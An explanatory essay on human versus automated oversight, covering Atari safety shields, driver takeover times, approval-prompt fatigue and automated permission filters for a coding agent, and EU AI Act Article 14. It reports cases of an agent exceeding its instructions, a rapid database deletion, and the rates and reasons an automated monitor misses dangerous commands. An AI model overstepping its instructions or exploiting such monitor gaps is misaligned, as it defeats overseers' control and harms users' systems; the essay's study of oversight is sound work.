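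Atari games allow a fairly direct comparison between a human overseer and an automated one. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety rules for games, such as not letting a gun overheat. Leading agents all broke 24 of them, and only four rules held for every agent. The team then built a shield that runs the game's own software a few steps ahead and rejects actions that lead to a violation. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent the simple violations, without a person having to watch for hours.

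The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the shield looks ahead. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. A bowling ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before it misses the pins, which is much further ahead than the shield can look. On a real street, there is also no exact copy of the world to run ahead.

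A shield works better than a person when people can state the danger precisely and know how it arises, especially if the system acts quickly or makes millions of decisions. It can keep drones apart all day, while a person would tire. A person does better when nobody thought to describe the danger, or when the right action depends on what someone meant. For example, a driver can understand that patrol cars across a road mean "stop", even if no rule mentions them. This helps only if the person is paying attention and has enough time.

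### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, of people taking control from a car that was driving itself. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.87 seconds, when drivers only had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown.

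Drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. Where the mean takeover time was longer, the times also varied more, so a system designed around the average driver leaves many others too little time. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts reduced takeover time by about 65%, but a car can give an alert only if it has detected the problem.

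Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in 10 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, reports that giving drivers a long time to respond can make them less alert, so warning them much earlier is only a partial solution.

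Software leaves even less time to intervene. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds, in which a person watching would have had to notice the command, understand what it would delete and stop it. Commands that act this fast have to be checked before they run.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

Approval prompts provide that check, but people stop reading them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

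An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the company's automatic filter, blocked 89% of the same commands.

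The filter missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Adding the testers' decisions to the filter's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The difference is too large to explain easily by Anthropic's interest in selling the product, or by the possibility that people take more care with their own files than with a test environment. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people for approval does not work, but he points out that the filter still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

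The filter does worse when the danger depends on the user's intentions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The filter missed 17% of them, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who read the prompt would know whether they had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

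People seem to examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so these rates don't show how many dangers they would catch. As users gain experience, they also shift from approving each action to supervising the agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic figures showing that new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

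### Help on request

Remote assistance uses less human time because people deal only with the cases the system cannot handle. Auto mode works similarly. When it blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way, and a person must step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor reports that its automatic reviewer interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

Asking a person for help works if the system can wait safely. A coding agent can pause for an hour, but a car has to reach a safe place to stop while it waits for a human assistant. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every four hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, about eight assistants would be busy, so a team of 12 could normally cope. But cars with the same software tend to have trouble in the same situations. If a power cut switched off the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars asked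 for help at once, the last would wait almost three hours.

### When intervention does harm

If the machine judges better than the person, human intervention could cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In the off-switch calculation, waiting for a person stopped being worthwhile once that person was wrong more than about 36% of the time.

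Human drivers can have a worse average record than the car and still reduce crashes by intervening, because they do not intervene in average situations. Suppose that on almost every stretch of road, the car has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing and the human driver has a five-in-a-million chance. At confusing roadworks, the car's chance is 1,000 in a million and the driver's is 10. A million takeovers at roadworks would then prevent 990 crashes, while a million needless takeovers elsewhere would add four. Intervention reduces crashes overall if more than about one takeover in 250 happens at roadworks. If the handover itself adds a risk of 10 in a million, the threshold rises to one in 71.

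Human intervention does harm when people cannot tell which situations the machine handles badly, or when they handle those situations no better themselves. It also does harm when waiting is dangerous. A car that waited three seconds for approval to make an emergency stop at 100 km/h would travel 83 metres before braking. Approval suits actions that are hard to undo and safe to postpone, such as deleting a database.

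An ineffective overseer can do harm indirectly by making a system seem safer than it is. Suppose a reviewer catches 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands. If a company relies on that reviewer to give the agent wider access, and the agent then attempts 16% more dangerous commands, about as many will get through as with the narrower access and no review.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for problems, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough in practice. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what,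 and most still approved the dangerous command.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly bought time and left the demands on high-risk systems excessive.
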